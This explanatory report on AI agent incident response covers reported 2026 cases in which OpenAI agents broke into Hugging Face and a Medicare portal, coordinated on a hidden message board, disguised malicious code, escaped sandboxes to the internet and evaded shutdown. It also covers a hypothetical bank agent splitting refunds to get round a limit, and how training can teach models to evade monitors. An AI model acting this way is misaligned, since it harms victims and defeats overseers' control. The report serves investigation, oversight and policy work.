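US House records list the bill as introduced, and it was still a proposal in late October. On October 20, Frazier and Lisa Klaassen complained in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) that it remained unclear who would trigger kill switches, what the switches would turn off and when their use would be justified. A separate Senate bill, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, would leave the decision to shut down to companies. On September 16, Kennedy asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single objection can prevent. Rand Paul objected, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate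 over superintelligence risks* (2026), and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. His objection blocked passage by unanimous consent, but the Senate could still take up the bill through its ordinary process.

The House bill might not have applied to either of the summer's best-known cases. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking part in an evaluation when they attacked Hugging Face. Most of them also ran on a model that OpenAI had never offered to customers. In the Fable 5 case, the government was worried about what a jailbreak might make possible, but the bill allows an emergency order only after an incident has happened.

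## Finding the cause and deciding when to restart

OpenAI restarted its evaluations on July 7 after repairing the package service, but before its leaders knew about the agents' message board. A restart like this can easily happen when investigators examine only the damaged machine. They also need to establish why the agents acted as they did, and why the controls and the people in charge did not stop them.

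### What an incident leaves behind

Practice 5 of the US agencies' guidance deals with evidence. According to National Law Review, operators should keep the items in the first column below, as far as an investigation needs them:

| Evidence | What it can show | How an operator may lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, and the checkpoints (intermediate versions) saved during training | Whether the model still behaves this way, and when in training it began to | Someone deletes old versions to save space |
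| The environment in which the agent worked | What the agent could reach | Staff rebuild the machines before copying them |
| Sandbox and network logs | What the agent sent out, and when | The logs delete themselves after a set time |
| Reasoning traces, the model's written working | What the agent appeared to be trying to do | The supplier holds them, or nobody stored them |
| Refused actions | What the agent tried before something worked | The software records only actions that went through |

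Refused actions are easy to overlook because they have no effect. Suppose the regional bank finds that its agent paid one customer five refunds of $180. Each is under the agent's $200 limit, so the payment log shows five permitted payments. The record of refused actions shows that a minute earlier the agent tried to pay $900 and the payment system rejected it. The agent got around a limit, which makes this a level 3 incident on the bank's scale instead of level 2.

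Logs also need an accurate time for every action. The transcripts that OpenAI gave METR had only approximate times for the start and end of each run. METR had to estimate when everything in between happened, and tested its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

The bank could ask the agent why it split the refund. The agent will probably give a sensible-sounding answer, but it produces that answer after the event, and the answer may not describe what led to the payments. The Mitiga executive in TechRadar calls such an account a claim, which the bank has to check like any other. If the agent says the customer had been charged twice, the bank can look for the second charge. Finding it would show that the agent had a reason available, but not that it acted on it.

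Investigators would also like to reproduce the agent's behavior. A long run will seldom repeat exactly, because a model's choices are partly random, and the conditions have to match too. In July, those conditions included messages from hundreds of other agents. METR couldn't try this with the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and barred its own researchers from using it. That was reasonable containment, and it preserved the weights, but investigators need a sealed environment where they can run a suspect model.

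Investigators also need to run enough replays. If an agent misbehaves in 5% of replays, there is about a 60% chance that none of ten replays will reproduce the misbehaviour. It takes 59 replays to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

### Investigating with AI

Hugging Face had about 17,600 recorded actions to review after the July attack, which would take one person more than seven working weeks at a minute each. The company used AI for the analysis. The safety filters of commercial models blocked the work, presumably because attack logs are full of real attack commands, so the company ran an open-weight model, which anybody can download, on its own servers. This also kept any passwords in the logs inside the company.

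The filters on GPT-5.6 Sol also hindered METR's researchers at OpenAI until the company gave them a version without the cyber classifiers. The researchers called this version crucial. OpenAI also raised their processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens (word fragments) a minute. Hugging Face was the victim of an attack that was still under investigation, so it could not easily wait for a supplier to make an exception.

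The bank can settle most of this beforehand. It can choose a model for analysing logs and test it on the records of an old fraud case to see whether it refuses. It can name the person who will stop automatic deletion and copy the logs, the agent's instructions and permissions, and the model's version number. The supplier also has to agree to preserve its records, because, as the TechRadar executive points out, the supplier keeps the transcript of a hosted agent, while the customer holds the logs of the systems the agent acted on. The two sets of records then have to be compatible, and ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's workshop wanted common formats for documenting incidents.

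National Law Review adds that, where appropriate, lawyers should direct the investigation so that its findings stay privileged, meaning an opponent in court can't demand them. That protects the bank but may make it slower to tell other customers of the same model what it learns.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR and Redwood's inquiry is the main independent evidence on why OpenAI's agents acted as they did. Its three researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits between July 29 and August 16. They took no payment, but they used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The two sides agreed on seven questions about the agents, on topics such as their instructions, their reasoning and whether they concealed anything. Six closely resembled questions METR had proposed for such inquiries. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the benchmark had contributed, and chose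 the dates, June 26 to July 13.

The agreement barred the researchers from examining how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the breach extended, how OpenAI had investigated it, what OpenAI planned to change, and how the behaviour arose in training. So although they were the outsiders best placed to judge OpenAI's response, they didn't examine why the alert of June 27 failed to stop the run.

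Within those limits, the researchers had good access, and it improved as the work went on. They started with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. When they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 from a broader search, and they revised their report substantially. They had thought that "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing in the agents' messages, was a stage in a project. On their third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent. They might well have missed this error if they had made only the single two-day visit originally planned. To check how complete their records were, they chose 100 messages at random and looked for the runs that had produced them. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

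Many of the 1,300 transcripts ran to several million tokens. Even at one million tokens each, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours for one transcript and more than 30 working years for all of them. The researchers therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attacking agents. The reading agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, some of it wrong. One overlooked a large amount of data when it drew a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

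Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. When one attacker submitted malicious code under a harmless description, Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR noticed no case of Sol lying in its analysis, but says it can't rule out that Sol sometimes did.

Under Practice 5, published in October, people should verify key facts in addition to the cross-check by a different family of models. In August, that cross-check would have required either letting a competitor's model read OpenAI's transcripts or running an open-weight model on the premises. The second option seems feasible, and a future inquiry should probably insist on it.

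OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 verbatim passages of the agents' reasoning, compared with over 100 in the private version, and cut some context about how it had trained and used the main model. METR says the cuts removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR also says that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some decisions about drafting and redaction. METR's candour makes the findings about the agents more credible, but it also shows the weakness of having investigators depend on the goodwill of the company they are investigating.

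### A fuller inquiry

The day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR had published a description of what a thorough investigation would require. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the access it asked for, which can be set beside what it got:

| Access METR wanted | Access in the August inquiry |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
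| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts, with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | Outside the scope |
| Retraining without parts of the data, to see what changes | Outside the scope |

If training produced the behaviour, the last two rows are the most likely places to find the cause. METR acknowledged that such an investigation could take weeks or months, and suggested publishing basic facts sooner.

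A company can still refuse all of this. The alternative is an investigator that doesn't need the company's consent, like the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents. It can demand records and testimony, take charge of wreckage and decide for itself what to examine. Manufacturers lend it their experts but don't approve its report, and US law keeps that report out of lawsuits for damages, so companies risk less by being candid. In 2016 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board. A body with the transportation board's powers could have asked OpenAI's on-call staff why they let the run of June 27 continue.

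But air-accident investigations often last a year or more, and by then a developer would have replaced the model several times. Most people qualified to investigate AI incidents work for AI companies or hope to.

The companies' main objection is that investigators might carry secrets to rivals. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes how OpenAI handled this in a separate review over the summer. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary, and this time the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had cut. Anthropic has since offered METR "employee-like access" to its systems. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the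 offer excludes some information that Anthropic considers especially likely to leak, such as model architectures.

Companies have reason to fear leaks, since the design of a leading model is worth a great deal to a competitor. But that fear can make their own staff wary of talking to investigators. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had coordinated with METR, and Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* quotes him as saying he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, adds that OpenAI professes strong support for the safety auditing that the three called for in an open letter. Outsiders can't tell who is right. The next employees assigned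 to help investigators will want written rules about what they may share, and a company that wants a useful inquiry should supply them.

### Before the agents run again

Practice 7 covers the period between containment and restart. As National Law Review describes it, an operator should:

1. rebuild from verified copies of the model weights, the surrounding software and the tool settings;
2. patch the vulnerabilities the agent exploited, or report them to whoever can;
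3. check that the monitors, logs, network and permission limits, and shutdown mechanisms all work;
4. confirm that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it;
5. record the decision to restart and the risk that remains, and write a report on the incident.

The first step is harder for a model than for ordinary software. An operator can check whether an intruder has changed a software file by comparing its digital fingerprint with the original's. The same check on a model shows only that nobody has altered the weights since they were saved, and the model may have learned the unwanted behaviour before then. OpenAI's agents began leaving each other messages during training in May, so any version saved after that also needs behavioural tests.

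The operator can do the replay in the fourth step in two ways. It can feed the recorded actions to the new monitors to see whether they would have raised the alarm, or let the model run again from the same point to see whether it now acts differently. Suppose the bank's agent made a wrong refund in 5% of replays before a repair and in none of 60 replays afterwards. If the repair had achieved nothing, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing no wrong refunds in those 60 replays, so it probably helped. But an agent that still made wrong refunds in 1% of replays would pass the same test 55% of the time. Ruling out a 1% error rate with similar confidence takes about 300 replays without a wrong refund.

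The bank could restart with a cap of 15 refunds an hour and state in its record of the remaining risk that it hasn't ruled out a 1% fault. The cap would limit its losses to $3,000 an hour. The head of operational risk would sign the record, and the cap would go back up after a week without trouble.

Recovery from an incident during training must not reinforce the behaviour that led to the incident or make future misbehaviour harder to detect, a concern with no real equivalent in computer security. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 100 of 1,000 training runs and a monitor catches 80 of them. If the developer penalises those 80, training favours the 900 good runs, but also the 20 in which the agent misbehaved unnoticed. Enough of this training could produce a model that still misbehaves but never triggers the monitor.

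As a precaution, developers can keep a second monitor entirely out of training and use it to check whether misbehaviour has fallen or only become less visible. METR notes that OpenAI tries to avoid training on its models' written reasoning, which serves a similar purpose.

### The restarts of 2026

On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for completing tasks) for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a gradual restart. OpenAI restored a more limited way for models to run code, then assessed workloads one at a time, giving priority to safety research. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller ones to gather evidence about the model's behaviour and the safeguards. The wider monitoring added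 an estimated 20% to the monitored models' computing use.

OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. Starting small was sensible because a failure in a small run does less damage, and people can still learn from it. But the company had said only that it wanted "more evidence of alignment". It did not specify how much would be enough or what result would have kept the run on hold. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that companies should publish their criteria before making such a decision. It also says that hardly anyone has written about what the criteria should be.

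The new safeguards only partly worked on September 20, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours. Detection was still much faster than in July, when agents had internet access for days before any recorded alert.

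OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, but The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training and internal use of the models resumed on October 1. OpenAI gave its evidence on October 23, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. It had cut models in training off from the live internet and given them an offline imitation to practise on. It then had teams of its strongest agents try to break out of copies of its research systems. InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти знову намагалися обійти ізоляцію* (2026) adds that the agents received the source code and documentation of possible weaknesses, and that some tests assumed the inner defences had already failed.

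The agents broke out through previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws the agents found and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It also says the tests revealed no way out that agents could "trivially exploit" without its monitors noticing.

This is better evidence than the August restart had, because the tests could fail and did. But "trivially" does not rule out routes that take effort, and persistent agents are good at pursuing those. The finding also depends on someone acting on the alert or an automatic shutdown working, which is the part that failed in September. The tests were OpenAI's own, and the public saw the results three weeks after training had resumed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood had not verified OpenAI's repairs to the flaws they found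 in their separate summer review.

Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on July 23, before its review had identified any break-ins. It said on August 31 that it had also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and it has resumed part of its training. By then it had the classifier that blocks attempts to leave a test environment. Its search of 481 million transcripts is good reason to think it has found the worst of its past incidents, but that search doesn't test whether the new controls work.

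### Safety cases

In September OpenAI proposed making safety cases a requirement. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has required them for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, in response to the Piper Alpha disaster. A company making a safety case for a restart has to write down what it is relying on. For OpenAI in October, the main claim might have been that no agent in training could do serious harm outside the company. The supporting claims would be that agents can't easily reach the internet, that monitors will notice if they do, and that staff or software will then stop the run in time. The break-out tests provide evidence about the first two. To test the third, the company would need to time shutdowns of real runs, including some in which the automatic system is deliberately broken.

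The weakness of a safety case is that the company that wants to restart usually writes it. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board, even though the aircraft had a safety case. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as paperwork. A developer whose last restart went well could make the same assumption. That would be harder if the safety case listed, before the tests began, the results that would keep the system off, and if someone with no stake in the restart had to agree that none of them had occurred.

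## Telling affected parties, regulators and the public

An operator usually has to start reporting while the incident is still going on, although reporting comes last in the US agencies' list of stages. People whose systems or data an agent has reached need a warning early enough to change their passwords or fix the vulnerability. Authorities need a report that helps them see whether the same thing is happening elsewhere and whether the operator has obeyed the law. The public needs an account to judge the operator by, and may include victims not yet identified.

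Affected parties, regulators and the public also need to be told at different times. A warning to affected parties is most useful in the first hours and can be two sentences long. A report to regulators can follow within days, often by a legal deadline. A full public account may have to wait until the victim has fixed the vulnerability, because it would otherwise show other attackers where to look. A company that drafts one statement for all three audiences will probably send the warning too late, because its lawyers will still be editing the statement for the press.

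The agencies' last three practices follow the same division. Under Practice 8, operators notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including third parties that were not its final target. In July, that would have meant notifying Modal's customer as well as Hugging Face. National Law Review adds that operators should share timelines and transcripts with the victims' responders, and share what they learn with model developers, evaluators and infrastructure providers. Transcripts could save a victim a lot of work. Hugging Face had to piece together about 17,600 actions from its own logs, while OpenAI held the records from the agents' side. But transcripts may also contain a developer's secrets and working attack methods, so the developer and the victim need a secure way to exchange them.

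Under Practice 9, which covers reporting to government, operators first meet their legal obligations, such as reporting cybersecurity incidents to CISA, and then voluntarily tell the AI centres at NIST and NSA about control incidents and near misses. The voluntary report should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, which a report about compromised machines might leave out. According to MeriTalk, NIST still plans to examine what information AI incident reports need, so for now companies have to decide for themselves what to include.

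Under Practice 10, The Vanguard USA calls for operators to share details with the public "where appropriate, as early as feasible", which leaves a lot to the operator's judgement.

### OpenAI's notice to Australia

Early on June 19, 2026, Australian time (June 18 in the United States), an OpenAI agent with a task about medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and opened non-public files. The best account of what followed is Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. They allow the delay to be split up:

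| Interval | Australian dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | June 19 to August 12 at the latest | At most 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email | August 12 to September 10 | At least 29 days |
| From the email to somebody reading it | September 10 to 11 | About 36 hours |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | From September 10 | 9 days |

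The first two intervals add up to 83 days. The often-cited figure of 84 days runs from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email.

Detection took up about two-thirds of the delay. OpenAI found the breach in a review of billions of agent runs, which it began only after the break-in at Hugging Face, so nobody was looking for the first month. The other 29 days are harder to excuse, because OpenAI had already recorded the incident and needed only to tell the victim. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on October 6 that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that he conceded "our response here was not good enough" and concluded that it is better to inform people even with partial information.

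Partial information would have been useful here. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, confirmed on September 15 that the weakness in its portal was real, at least 34 days after OpenAI had recorded the incident. Until the agency fixed it, anybody else who found the weakness could have used it too. A message in August saying only that an agent had got in, and roughly where, would have let the agency start work a month earlier. OpenAI could have sent its assurance about patients later. (Its September email said that it had found no evidence of the agent reaching patient-level records.)

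OpenAI also sent the email to the wrong address, an inbox where members of the public report security problems. Staff check it only once a day, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*. The email described a "security vulnerability", and the agency seems to have handled it as a tip about a flaw in its software. Its security team opened the email on a Friday afternoon and began checking the claim on Monday. A notice like this should say in its first line that a break-in has happened, and the sender should also telephone. Recipients need to be ready to act on such notices too, since even CISA, a security agency, missed nine emails about its own leaked keys.

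In the released messages, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. The prime minister revealed it in late September, and OpenAI followed with an apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), dated September 28. Security researchers deal with this problem by setting a publication date in advance. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally gives a software company 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing the details. An operator and a victim could agree on a much shorter period, so that neither can keep the matter quiet indefinitely or surprise the other.

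OpenAI now promises to notify affected parties immediately and to send regular updates. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website* reports that it is also setting up a task force, with independent Australian experts, on notification and coordination with the government. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that by the October hearing, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents and was spending over $500,000 a day searching its records for more.

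Kwon also agreed at the hearing that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. This doesn't excuse the 29 days, but it matters when designing a penalty, because a penalty for late reporting wouldn't affect a company that never searches its records and so has nothing to report.

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, counts about four months between a breach by Google's Gemini model in May and Google's confirmation of it. Parnes is the Mitiga executive who complained that the practices neglect victims. Unlike Australia's figure, his can't be split into the time before and after discovery, because it doesn't show when Google first knew. Google's monitoring may have missed the breach until September, or Google may have detected it by June and kept quiet. Outsiders could tell which if companies published the date of discovery.

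### What the laws require

Few laws deal specifically with AI incidents, and most of those cover reporting to an authority. The table lists the main duties in California, New York and the European Union as of December 2026. "Serious incident" has the same core meaning throughout the EU rows: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

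| Rule | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Injury or death from stolen model weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; or a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | State Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority such as the police | Yes |
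| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Developers of the most advanced models | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours after determining that one has occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services | No, from January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A serious incident | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | Market surveillance authority of the country where it happened | Not in practice, because the high-risk duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
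| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Yes |
| EU general-purpose AI code of practice | Providers that signed its safety chapter | A serious incident, or a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | As for Article 55 | Yes, for signatories |

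The code is a voluntary way for a developer to show that it complies with Article 55, and it sets specific time limits for "undue delay". According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, signatories must follow their first report with an update every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. They must also look for incidents in outside sources such as news reports and give users a way to report them, which partly addresses the problem of companies that never look for incidents.

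Since 2023, China's rules on generative AI have given providers a different kind of duty, which the Institute describes as removing unlawful content and reporting it to the authorities. Under those rules, a provider would have to report a chatbot that says something forbidden, but might not have to report an agent that broke into a foreign website.

None of the five rules in the table clearly obliged OpenAI to tell Australia about the Medicare break-in. Most of California's triggers don't apply because nobody was hurt, and there is no public evidence that the agent deceived OpenAI in the way the remaining trigger requires. New York's law had not taken effect. The EU code covers cyberattacks, but the break-in happened outside the EU, the model was internal, and OpenAI could argue that a breach of a statistics portal was not serious.

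The rules also require developers to report to an authority but not to the victim, so a developer could meet every deadline in the table without contacting the organisation its agent had broken into. Privacy laws partly fill this gap where personal data are involved, but the files in Canberra apparently contained none. Australia's government is now considering a duty to report AI-related cybersecurity incidents, which both OpenAI and Anthropic say they would welcome. If the government wants the duty to cover a case like its own, it should require developers to report any unauthorised access, whether or not injury follows, and to notify the victim as well as the authority.

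### A bad weekend at the bank

The regional bank that uses a purchased model to settle card disputes has a different problem, because it is a deployer and most of these duties fall on developers. Suppose the developer changes the model one Friday. Over the weekend, the bank's agent sends 70 customers' statements to the wrong people and rejects 300 valid disputes worth $100 each. It also checks on a delivery by getting into a retailer's order system without permission, and tries to pay a $900 refund, which the payment system blocks. The bank is American, and the model is large enough for California's law to apply to its developer.

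| Event | What the bank must do | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| 70 statements go to the wrong people | Tell those customers, and perhaps its regulators, under banking and data-breach rules | Nothing under the AI laws; help the bank if their contract says so |
| 300 valid disputes rejected | Correct the decisions under the ordinary rules on card payments | Nothing |
| Agent enters the retailer's system | Nothing under the AI laws, though Practice 8 recommends warning the retailer | Nothing under California's law unless someone is hurt or the harm is catastrophic |
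| $900 refund blocked | Nothing | Nothing |

The bank's clearest duty to notify anyone comes from older law and concerns personal data. It must put the rejected disputes right, but it need not report them as an AI incident. Some of the 300 customers may accept the decision, and nobody will count those who do. The retailer may never find out that an agent was in its system. The blocked refund is a near miss that the bank could report voluntarily under Practice 9, but that would help others only if the agencies pass on what they learn.

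Operating in Europe would not change much. The bank's agent would probably fall outside the EU's high-risk rules, which cover deciding who gets credit but don't list card disputes. If the rules did apply, from December 2027 the bank would have to report a serious incident immediately to the agent's provider, and then to the authorities.

The largest harm that no one has to report is harm spread across all the developer's customers. If 500 banks use the same model and each wrongly rejects 300 disputes averaging $100, 150,000 people lose a total of $15 million. Each bank sees only a small local problem, and California's law counts property damage as catastrophic only above $1 billion.

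A contract can cover some of this. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's workshop saw a need for stronger contract terms on incident notices and vendors' responsibilities. The contract should set a time limit, such as a day, for warning the bank about other customers' faults, and the bank should promise the same in return. The confidentiality clause also has to allow the bank to warn a third party like the retailer, or its lawyers may spend the first day of an incident checking whether it can.

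### The argument over 24 hours

Suppliers' warnings and reports to the government are both more useful when they arrive early, and some people want the law to require this. Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposed that developers of advanced models notify a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering an incident. The agency could also coordinate an emergency response. He modelled the proposal on US rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research.

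Ortega's definition of an incident is more original than his deadline. The developer would write a "national security case" before releasing a model, which is a safety case limited to threats to national security. One claim might be that the model can't help an amateur find and exploit software flaws. Any event that weakens a claim then counts as an incident, even if nobody has come to harm. This definition would include near misses that California's law doesn't cover, and it gives staff something fairly definite to check an event against. But the scheme covers only models already released to the public, so it wouldn't have covered the internal agents of last summer. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write such cases for internal use as well.

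A broad trigger works poorly with a short deadline, though. A new research paper or a clever prompt posted online might weaken some claim in the case, and the developer would have a day to decide whether to report it. The developer might report everything, which would leave the agency with the same problem as the developer with a thousand false alarms a week. Or it might not count anything as discovered until it was certain.

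NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from the May workshop, warns against deadlines too short for thorough analysis. This concern has some merit because early accounts of AI incidents are often wrong. A regulator who relied on what OpenAI's staff reported on July 23, when they had missed a running copy from the research model's family, would have moved on too soon. A mistaken warning can also lead the people who receive it to take a service down unnecessarily.

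The objection is much stronger against a fast final report than against a fast first notice. In a first notice, the company can state what it doesn't know. Hugging Face did so in its July 16 disclosure, which was both early and correct. US banks already work this way. Since 2022 they have had 36 hours to tell their federal regulator after determining that a computer incident has seriously disrupted their services, and the rule prescribes no particular form for the notice, so a phone call is enough. The EU code's sequence of a first report, updates and a final report is also a sensible compromise, although its first deadline is longer than warning a victim requires.

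If the reporting deadline had run from August 12, when the breach was discovered, Australia would have learned of the breach 55 days after it happened under a 24-hour rule and 69 days after under a 15-day rule, instead of 83. Even the strictest proposal would not have shortened the 54 days before discovery, and a developer that wants to detect breaches sooner has to pay for monitoring.

Companies also worry, reasonably, that a quick notice could hurt them in court. Australia's government is considering whether the Medicare breach broke the law, and OpenAI's own email would be obvious evidence. National Law Review expects the agencies' new definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation, so an engineer who writes "control incident" in an email on the first day may have conceded a point that a lawyer would have wanted to dispute. It also notes that the agencies'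 document does not address legal privilege.

A company can reduce the risk by stating only observed facts in the first notice and classifying the incident later. Lawmakers can reduce it further. The US aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it to a confidential NASA scheme within ten days, with exceptions for accidents and crimes. A similar scheme for AI near misses would give developers a reason to look for them. It would be harder to justify for incidents with victims, who may want compensation and are entitled to know whom to ask for it.

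Staying silent also carries legal and political risks. Much of the anger at OpenAI in Australia was about the delay. At the same hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards said the company would tell the Australian authorities about an incident "within a matter of days, or sooner". Anthropic took nine days to tell the Philadelphia police about the false murder tip, and the hearing took place eight days into that period.

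### Sharing among developers

Developers also share information voluntarily through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its members have signed an agreement to share information about flaws in models, such as jailbreaks; attempts to steal or manipulate models; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as advanced hacking. According to the slides from NIST's workshop, the Forum has no part in mandatory reporting, and governments should not design sharing schemes that inadvertently trigger a legal duty to report. The concern is presumably that engineers would stop talking to each other if any conversation might count as a report to the government.

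Fast, informal sharing between competitors could help them find problems sooner. Anthropic searched its own records only after OpenAI's public disclosure in July. If OpenAI had told other developers in late May that its agents were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet, Anthropic might have started looking two months earlier. Such a warning would fit the agreement if OpenAI counted the behaviour as a dangerous capability. However, OpenAI's own incident leaders didn't know about the behaviour in May.

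Outsiders can't easily judge whether the agreement works. In an assessment that predates the incidents of 2026, the Future of Life Institute said it was unclear exactly how the agreement was being implemented and used. It also found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. The Forum's members are developers, so a bank with a faulty agent, or a government agency that an agent has broken into, gets no warning through the Forum unless a member chooses to pass one on.

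## Crises too large for one organisation

A company writing a response plan usually assumes that it can stop its own system, that the suppliers it calls will have time to help, and that stopping will do less harm than carrying on. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the incident is too large for the plan to handle.

Suppose a faulty change to one model disrupts banks, hospitals and freight companies on the same morning. If the developer has 50 specialists who can each help 10 customers a day, it needs 20 days to help 10,000. Someone has to decide which customers to help first, hospitals before shops for example, but the developer may not know which ones provide vital services. Or suppose copies of an agent are running on rented machines in a dozen countries. Each hosting company can remove only the copies it finds, and any copy it misses can start more.

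Shutting systems down can also endanger people. In May 2017 WannaCry, malicious software that locks files for ransom, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Chatham House, a British policy institute, recounts that some British hospital trusts turned off their own systems as a precaution because central advice had not reached them early enough. These shutdowns probably caused part of the disruption to patients.

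None of the AI incidents of 2026 was too large for one organisation to handle. OpenAI's agents reached several other organisations, but OpenAI could stop them once it knew what they were doing. The proposals for larger crises therefore deal with something that has not yet happened.

### Four proposals

A hypothetical case helps to compare them. At 3 a.m. on a Sunday, a developer discovers that copies of its agent are running on other companies' machines in six countries and that it can't shut them down.

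Somani and colleagues, writing for the research organisation RAND, studied cases like this, in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system. They call this "loss of control". They found no clear thresholds for when these incidents should trigger an emergency response, and no consensus on which warning signs matter most. They want governments and developers to agree on a definition and on criteria for detection, developers to write and practise escalation procedures, and governments to consider making reports compulsory. With these measures in place, the developer's staff in the Sunday case would know that they had to escalate, but they would still need someone in government to call.

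In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) proposed a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency. In one of their scenarios, a company lets its AI system take over much of its research, and some worried employees don't know whom in government to tell. So the government would also interview developers' employees regularly and place auditors inside the companies, as nuclear regulators place resident inspectors at power plants. A federal emergency unit would forecast dangerous capabilities, coordinate departments and alert national security advisers. This would get the news to the White House quickly, but it is less clear who would then order the hosting companies to act, although Wasil and colleagues do ask the government to define each agency's responsibilities.

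In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security, Egan, Michaels and Withers treat incident response as a public need that private companies mostly control. Companies own almost 94% of the computing power in the United States and employ many of the people who understand the models. Egan and colleagues want AI companies to help update CISA's response playbooks, join the planned centre for sharing information about AI threats, and take part in regular exercises with officials. They also want agencies to draft policies for particular emergencies in advance. Officials and companies would then already know each other when a crisis began, but a hosting company could still refuse to cooperate.

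In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) considers only the worst cases, in which nobody controls a system and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. He separates accidents from adversarial cases. In an accident, AI systems may interact too fast for people to follow, and disconnecting them with automatic circuit-breakers should end the incident. In an adversarial case, a system works against the people trying to stop it, so officials take increasingly severe measures and keep each in place until they verify that the threat is gone.

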